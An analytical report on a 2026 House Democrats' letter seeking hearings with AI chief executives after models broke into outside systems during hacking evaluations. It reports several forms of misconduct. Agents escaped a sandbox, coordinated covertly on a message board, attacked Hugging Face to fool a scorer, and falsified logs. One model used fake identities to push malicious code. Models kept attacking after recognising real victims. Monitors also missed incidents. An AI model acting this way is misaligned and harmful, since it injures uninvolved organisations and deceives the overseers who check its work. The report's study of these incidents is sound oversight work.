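# The August 2026 letter from House Democrats asking Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI company chief executives

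## Who wrote to Speaker Johnson, and what did they ask for?

On August 10, 2026, nineteen Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican from Louisiana, to ask for open hearings with the chief executives of the country's largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led the group. In the three weeks before the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, had disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The signers wanted the executives to answer for the break-ins in public and under oath.

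Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) opened and closed their six-paragraph letter by asking that the House schedule the hearings "immediately" and that Johnson work with "the committees of jurisdiction" to make this happen "without delay." These are the congressional committees whose assigned subjects include the matter at hand. The signers named none, but the plural fits a letter about both hacking and jobs, since in the House cybersecurity falls largely to the Committee on Homeland Security and employment to the Committee on Education and Workforce. The request went to Johnson because Democrats were in the minority and could not call a hearing themselves.

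An open hearing is a committee session that the public can watch, whereas committees usually hold briefings in private. "The CEOs of the largest AI companies should answer questions under oath," the signers wrote, and Americans should also have a chance to hear independent experts on the dangers of the technology. They thought the public deserved to learn how the incidents happened, how far mistakes or even negligence by the companies were to blame, and which rules would prevent a repeat. In a separate paragraph, they raised the threat of mass unemployment but included no specific question about it for the witnesses.

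The signers did not propose a date or a number of hearings, suggest any experts, or specify which companies count as the largest. Johnson could have met the request with anything from one joint session with two executives to a series of hearings across several committees.

### Terms and dates

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take many actions in a row, such as running programs or using websites, without a person approving each one. The models in these incidents were working as agents during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These evaluations mostly measured hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide secret information on another machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it.

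Developers run such a test in a sandbox, a computer test environment that they intend to keep closed off from the outside. This isolation is important because they often first remove some of the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that normally stop a publicly available model from doing harm. Developers can't find out the most a model can do with all of its safeguards on. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for running its evaluation without the filters it applies to its public products.

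Logs are the recorded actions, outputs and reasoning text of a model during a test. Anthropic calls its own logs "transcripts." Logs can be very long. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reports more than 17,000 events in the log of the attack on the company's systems.

The public events began with that disclosure on July 16, when Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the models were its own. Casar first called for hearings on July 29, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. On August 3, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing. On August 5, Meta reported that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta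 AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The letter to Johnson followed on August 10.

On July 29, Casar had already called for most of what he later asked of the Speaker. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's model had also attacked software that a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, was running on Modal's platform. "Sam Altman should answer questions under oath," Casar wrote in a social media post that Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* reproduced. He also urged immediate public hearings with "the CEOs of big AI companies" about national security and American jobs, so he linked the hacking to employment from the start. Anthropic disclosed its incidents the next day, which means Casar asked for several chief executives to testify when only one company was known to have had an incident.

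### The executives they meant

The signers named OpenAI and Anthropic in the letter to Johnson, but no executives. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei testified before the Senate in July 2023. In November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee asked him to appear at a hearing on Chinese state hackers' use of an Anthropic product, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

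The signers almost certainly meant Altman and Amodei. Casar had asked for Altman by name on July 29, and on the day of the letter to Johnson, he and other Democrats also wrote to Altman and Amodei directly. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that the signers wanted hearings with the two men, and named them both. That is a fair reading of the intention, but the letter's phrase "America's largest Artificial Intelligence (AI) companies" is broader and would ordinarily include Google and Meta as well.

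Meta's absence from the letter is a little odd, because the company had made its disclosure five days earlier and both leaders' offices listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic when they announced the letter. The signers may have agreed on the text before August 5. Senator Bernie Sanders included Meta when he called on Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Monday to pause developing new models, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*.

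### The two leaders

Casar represents a Texas district that runs from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio, and he was a labor organizer before entering Congress. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, an alliance of nearly 100 members of Congress on the left of the Democratic Party. Its members elected him unopposed in December 2024, according to his office's *Greg Casar Elected as Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair* (2024). The post gives him a following and a platform, but no power to summon anyone. Legisletter's *Representative Gregorio Casar, Democratic from Texas* also lists him as a member of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which investigates all areas of federal policy, and the Committee on Education and Workforce.

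His earlier work on AI was mostly about workers and consumers. In 2025 he and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced a bill against using personal data to set individual prices and wages. In May 2026 he and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on AI companies to fund programs for workers replaced by AI. On August 7, three days before the letter, he introduced another bill on AI-driven unemployment with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Tlaib and Foushee both signed the letter to Johnson. This background may help explain why the letter, which was prompted by computer break-ins, includes a paragraph about jobs.

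Ramirez had a closer connection to the subject as the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. MeriTalk reported that she took the post on April 28, 2026, after Eric Swalwell of California resigned from Congress, and that the role includes leading the Democrats' oversight of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The subcommittee held a hearing on advanced AI and cybersecurity on June 4. In her *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Delia Ramirez*, Ramirez (2026) said AI development was speeding ahead "with nearly no standards, rules, or regulations."

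Ramirez and the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, sent the August 3 request to OpenAI. "Safety, security, and innovation must coexist," they wrote, as quoted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ogles was therefore willing to question OpenAI a week before the letter to Johnson, but he and Ramirez had asked one company for a briefing. The Democrats' letter to Johnson asked for public testimony under oath from the heads of several companies. It also accused Congress of having "completely failed" to respond to AI, and no Republican signed it.

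Delia Ramirez was on medical leave when the letter went out. She had announced on July 29, in her office's *Ramirez Statement on Medical Leave* (2026), that she would be away for several weeks over the August recess and that her offices would continue their work. When her staff published the letter to Johnson, they added a note describing the letter as a reflection of her office's work during her absence.

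### The nineteen signers

Nineteen members signed the letter, but the two offices that announced it gave different numbers. Greg Casar's office wrote in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) that he had led 18 members, counting everyone except him. Delia Ramirez's office wrote in *Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) that she and Casar had led 17, which leaves both of them out of the count.

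All 19 signers are Democrats. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia, may speak and serve on committees but cannot vote on whether the full House passes a bill. The other 18 are among the House's 435 voting members and come from 12 states. Texas has the most signers, with four: Casar, Joaquin Castro, Jasmine Crockett and Sylvia Garcia. Ro Khanna was the only signer from California, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices in San Francisco.

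At least seven of the nineteen signers held leadership positions in the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Besides Casar, Jesús García of Illinois was its whip, the member who rounds up votes, and Ramirez, Khanna and Tlaib were vice chairs. Becca Balint of Vermont and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona led its policy task forces on corporate greed and the cost of living, according to the caucus. Casar appears to have gathered signatures first from the people he worked with most.

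### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

House Democrats sent separate letters to Altman and Amodei the same day, asking their companies to publish the logs of the incidents and to answer written questions by August 24. Casar led both letters with Doris Matsui of California, who did not sign the letter to Johnson. The letter to Altman, which Greg Casar's office (2026) published in full, has 29 signatures. The letter to Amodei has 22, according to both the signed copy and the list in *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Greg Casar's office, 2026), though MeriTalk reported 23.

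Of the nineteen members who wrote to Johnson, all but Tlaib and Norton also signed both the letter to OpenAI and the one to Anthropic. Everyone who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI letter. The three letters have 31 different signers in total.

| Letters signed | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 17 | Casar, Ramirez, Ansari, Balint, Castro, Crockett, Foushee, Jesús García, Sylvia Garcia, Grijalva, Khanna, Lee, Lynch, McClain Delaney, McClellan, McGovern, Velázquez |
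| Speaker only | 2 | Norton, Tlaib |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 5 | Matsui, Foster, Jackson, Jayapal, Ryan |
| OpenAI only | 7 | Barragán, Craig, Deluzio, Hoyle, Subramanyam, Tonko, Whitesides |

More House Democrats support hearings than the nineteen who signed the letter to Johnson. The other twelve members signed a letter to Altman, which states in its first paragraph that "Congress must hold oversight hearings" and conduct a full investigation. They did not sign anything that day asking for chief executives to testify under oath.

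## What had the companies' AI models done?

By August 10, the public knew of break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to trick real people online. OpenAI's incident was by far the largest, but the signers could have known only part of it, because the fullest accounts did not appear until August 26.

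### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 capture-the-flag tasks, in which agents try to find hidden information called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and they looked for ways to cheat and ended up inside another company's systems.

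Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the live systems behind its services and spread through them over a weekend. The AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

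OpenAI's staff did not realize that the announcement described their own models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research network led them to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

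In that disclosure, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced safeguards. The company wrote that the models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. On July 28 it added that they had also used leaked credentials for four accounts on four other services. It stressed that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

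### The larger picture of August 26

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published its technical report, and three outside researchers published their own, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

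The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier picture of one or two agents, which slightly overstates the surprise because Hugging Face had described a "swarm" from the start. But OpenAI's July disclosure had not mentioned a message board, or agents from separate test runs organizing one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left for their own tasks and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make those tasks fail. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

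Many of them noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond the test. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then continued. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data.

The investigators also revised their explanation of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags for their tasks. They had also read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this scorer, and less to steal answers. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

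The same worry led agents to try to falsify their own logs. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the logs the investigators evaluated contained some actions disguised as others. All the falsification they found was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Still, readers of these logs, which House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish, can't assume that every recorded action is what it appears to be.

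The damage was larger than Hugging Face's first notice suggested. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal services, including its messaging platform. They launched further attacks from customer software they had compromised on Modal's platform, though Modal says the platform itself was not affected. From July 13 to July 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's research network and gained full administrator access to part of it. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

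### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble had begun on May 12, while OpenAI was training new research models. An agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents for help. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had used information from this first message board to reach the internet. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment used leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack.

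Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the server failed late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

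OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This seems inconsistent with the June 27 alert, unless the people who investigated that alert never passed on their findings. The company conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals and that it had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning text to these evaluations. It estimated that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

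Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access and the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened, but some of its employees had seen parts of the problem almost from the beginning.

This account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers had a much narrower job. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on July 7 to July 13, a period OpenAI chose, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary. Their work did not cover the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

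OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted logs. Their findings on how the agents behaved are therefore fairly solid, but no independent party has publicly confirmed who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

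Some of this was probably public before August 26. OpenAI had described the training incidents and the attack on its own network in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in early August. The letter's signers may have heard about the talk, but they did not yet have the number of agents or the full account with dates.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23, Anthropic began searching the logs of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and within a day it had found three break-ins at three organizations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

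The six runs involved three models. In every run, the testers had given Claude a capture-the-flag challenge and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a mistake in setting up the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, in four runs of the same test. The invented company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but it didn't stop. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had omitted.

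Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model stole credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay," but it then reasoned that it must be in a simulation.

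The last of the three was an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't reliably act as its developers intend. It argued that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and it was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own. This was Anthropic's published position when House Democrats wrote their letters.

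Anthropic abandoned much of that position in early September. While gathering logs for METR in August, it had found that its first search missed a set of test runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had overlooked the incident for about seven months. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million logs and found no other case as severe.

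Anthropic also took back its explanation, writing, "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed." It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

This change of mind came partly from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The research model, restarted in the same way, usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. That possibility removes most of the reassurance Anthropic had taken from the decision in July.

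In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how far these results carry over to the real world. It still sees an important difference from OpenAI's case, because each Claude model worked alone on its assigned task and none tried to hide what it had done.

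Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers logs from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. On paper, METR has much broader access than its staff had at OpenAI.

### Irregular and the tests of Meta's and OpenAI's models

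Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments in all four Anthropic incidents. The startup has offices in Israel and the United States, and leading AI developers hire it to test their models for security risks before release. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) pointed out that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all broke into outside organizations during tests with Irregular.

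OpenAI disclosed its case on August 4, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular had told the company on July 29 that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as an invented target. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the model had also found and used credentials to operate the site. As with Anthropic's models, the testers had told the model that it had no internet access.

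On August 5, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach the same day and said its testing partner had mistakenly given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta did not name the company. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

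Irregular published its own explanation on August 14, four days after the letter to Johnson. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company and failed to notice that it matched a real but little-known web domain. They had also left internet access on by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* put the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The incidents usually happened hundreds of steps into a run and were hard to spot because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker.

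Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single test scenario, and that the later disclosures did not really describe separate incidents. If so, models from three companies probably attacked the same website, or one with a similar name, and there were fewer victims than the announcements suggest. But a single scenario can't explain everything, because Anthropic described a different invented scenario for each of its three July incidents, and neither the PyPI package nor the scan of 9,000 targets fits Irregular's description. The Record noted that Irregular's post did not give the total number of incidents.

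Meta blamed an error by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and listed checks that either company could have made. Nobody had confirmed before the tests that the internet was off or watched the logs closely enough to see the break-ins as they happened. These ordinary lapses bear on the signers' question about negligence. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, and its models found a way around the barrier.

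### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, to match a human attacker's working conditions, and had switched off the models' hacking filters. Between July 25 and July 28, in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

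In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, software that volunteers maintain in public. It then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

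AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and shut down all the runs within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the worst actions had already happened. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

An impossible task was again part of the explanation. In some runs, AISI had set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent had reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, because it had not expected models with safety training to need such instructions.

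AISI and Anthropic both published follow-up studies in October. AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and found Mythos 5 often claimed, for reasons that did not hold up, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. These findings make it hard to excuse such behavior on the grounds that a model thought it was in a test.

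Anthropic was similarly harsh, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It counted nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's actions affected real people and organizations. Both studies found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing that they are in a test.

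The table separates what the companies, AISI and the press had published by the letter's date from what came out afterwards. It leaves out OpenAI's Black Hat talk.

| Incident | Known on August 10 | Came out later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Two models broke into Hugging Face, attacked a Modal customer's application and used accounts on other services | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and some 700 joined the attack; first internet access by May 26; internal alerts on June 27 and July 5 |
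| Anthropic's models | Three models broke into three organizations, the earliest in April | A fourth incident, from January; deleted records in one of the first three; Anthropic's view that its models had been reckless |
| OpenAI's and Meta's models in tests with Irregular | One real website and one unnamed company breached after a setup error | Irregular's account of a single faulty scenario |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known harm | In simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said that real people would be harmed |

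## What does the letter argue, and does each step hold?

The signers made their case to Speaker Johnson in fewer than 400 words. In order, Casar and colleagues argued that:

1. AI models broke into other organizations' systems, and these incidents were serious in themselves.
2. The incidents may warn of much worse to come if models keep advancing without regulation.
3. Hospitals, banks and other institutions that Americans count on could be at risk.
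4. The public deserves to know what caused the incidents, whether negligence by the companies played a part, and what rules would prevent a repeat.
5. AI also threatens the jobs of millions of American workers.
6. Congress has "completely failed to respond."
7. The chief executives should therefore answer questions under oath, and the public should hear from independent experts.

They offered evidence for the break-ins and a little for the job losses, and simply asserted the rest.

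### How accurate is the account of the break-ins?

The signers described the break-ins in four sentences. None is badly wrong, but several phrases are loose.

The House Democrats' errors about OpenAI were mostly understatements. They wrote of "a model," although OpenAI had attributed the attack to a combination of models from the start. They also wrote that the model had "reportedly" escaped, and in their sentence that word also applies to the attack and the days online. But OpenAI had confirmed both the escape and the attack on July 21. A week later it identified the program with the unknown flaw as Artifactory, which it used to supply software packages to its test environments. "Reportedly" was justified only for the claim that the model roamed the internet "without detection for days," because OpenAI's written disclosures had not yet given dates.

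That claim has held up fairly well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. "Without detection" is a little too strong, though, because Hugging Face caught the intruder on its own and an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in May.

The sentences on Anthropic are weaker. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, while Claude used a connection that Anthropic and Irregular had left open by mistake. Anthropic wrote that no model had deliberately tried to escape. But directly after describing OpenAI's escape, the signers wrote that Anthropic's models "left the testing environment to hack another entity," and a reader would naturally assume that the same thing had happened at both companies. The phrase "to hack another entity" also fits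 the PyPI case badly, because Mythos 5 did not know that the security company existed when it published its malicious package.

The signers knew about the open connection. Seventeen of them also signed the same day's letter to Amodei, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), which mentions the "misconfiguration" and notes that the models had not exploited an unknown flaw. They may have left the misconfiguration out of the letter to Johnson for brevity, but it affects what a regulator should require. Checking a network setting would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, while OpenAI needed a barrier that could withstand an attacker able to find unknown flaws.

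*Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026), a commentary republished by EDRM, warned on August 10 against treating the disclosures as "one repeated failure." It also covered a fourth developer, Moonshot AI of China, whose test environment allowed too many outside connections.

"Anthropic failed to detect these attacks for months" is true of the earliest case then known, which dated from April and went unnoticed until July 24. It exaggerates the delay for the research model. In a follow-up letter to Amodei, Casar (2026) placed that incident in June, so it went unnoticed for less than two months and perhaps for only a few weeks. Anthropic's July report gave no separate date for the Mythos 5 case. The claim later looked understated because of a fourth incident, from January, but nobody knew of that incident on August 10.

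The press release is less accurate than the letter. In it, Greg Casar's office wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced that their models "escaped test environments," but only OpenAI had. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular had told Reuters that the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape."

### Were the incidents serious in themselves?

A defender of the companies could point out that these were tests of hacking skill. The testers had deliberately removed safeguards, told the models to attack something and, in Anthropic's case, described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Both companies have evidence that their ordinary products would have behaved differently. In OpenAI's later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic found that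 the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three July incidents.

The instructions do seem partly to blame. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The old wording described the environment, incorrectly as it turned out, and did not forbid internet access.

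This explains the incidents but does not make them less serious. The companies whose data the models took had not agreed to be part of a test. Anthropic conceded in July that running a model without safeguards is safe only if the test environment contains it. Its evidence on monitoring is also less reassuring than its result for the filters. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's mistaken insistence that it was in a simulation. In his follow-up letter, Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic can check its assurances about safeguards while it withholds the logs.

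The companies no longer dispute the point. Anthropic called its incidents "serious" in September, and OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack "should never have occurred." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### Do they warn of something worse?

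The signers wrote that the incidents "may be the canary in the coal mine," meaning an early warning of danger. This claim is modest and hard to refute. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler came close to objecting in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, writing that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern." But it accepted in the same sentence that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

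Anthropic's data supports a better objection. Newer Claude models misbehave less in simulations, so more advanced models may be safer, which would weaken the signers' argument. But OpenAI found that the more capable of its two models did most of the damage. During a training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly tried to probe the test environment and communicated with each other when forbidden to. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into the original, copied it and received a high score.

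A lot therefore depends on how a company trains its models. Greater capability doesn't settle the matter either way, but it makes mistakes in training more harmful. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon.

The words "without regulation" are harder to defend, because the signers did not name a rule that would have prevented any of the incidents. Even Europe's existing law might not have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The OpenAI model that led the attack never went on the market. A US law that copied the European one would leave the same gap, which is a good reason to ask witnesses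 about rules for models still under development. The signers did want hearings to cover "the types of regulation required," so they treated the question of which rules are needed as open.

### Hospitals and banks

No known victim was a hospital or a bank, and the letter does not explain how "this sort of instability" would reach one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it held something useful for their test, and they had no such reason to attack a hospital.

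Anthropic's cases make the fear more plausible, because who was attacked depended largely on chance, such as a shared name, a broad scan or an automatic download. A hospital with an exposed password could have been among the victims. Irregular wrote that the website in its faulty scenario lacked several common security practices, so most advanced models could easily break into it. Many small institutions are probably no better protected. Forlini also gave an attack on a bank or hospital as an example of a possible worse breach.

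### Is the public owed answers the companies had not given?

One could argue that Congress should have waited, because companies that report their own failures deserve some credit and public questioning under oath might discourage others from doing the same. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had noticed and published them within a week. OpenAI had promised a technical report before the letter was sent and delivered it 16 days after.

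Meta confirmed its breach only after The Information had reported it from unnamed sources, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The Next Web was therefore too generous when it wrote that the company involved had disclosed every incident itself. The early disclosures also left out a great deal. In July the public did not know about OpenAI's message board and missed alerts, or about the records Claude had deleted. The companies may not have known all of this either, but the signers were right not to assume that the first accounts were complete.

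Irregular's mid-August post gave even less detail. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." A congressional committee could press Irregular for the dates and totals it left out.

### What would negligence require?

The signers asked about "failures or potential negligence" without accusing anyone. In American law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A person suing for it generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

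Courts often decide whether a defendant was negligent by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so the probability for any single run was tiny. But developers run these tests many thousands of times, and one check that the internet was off could have protected every run of a given test. The burden of making that check was also tiny, so the case for a breach of duty looks fairly strong.

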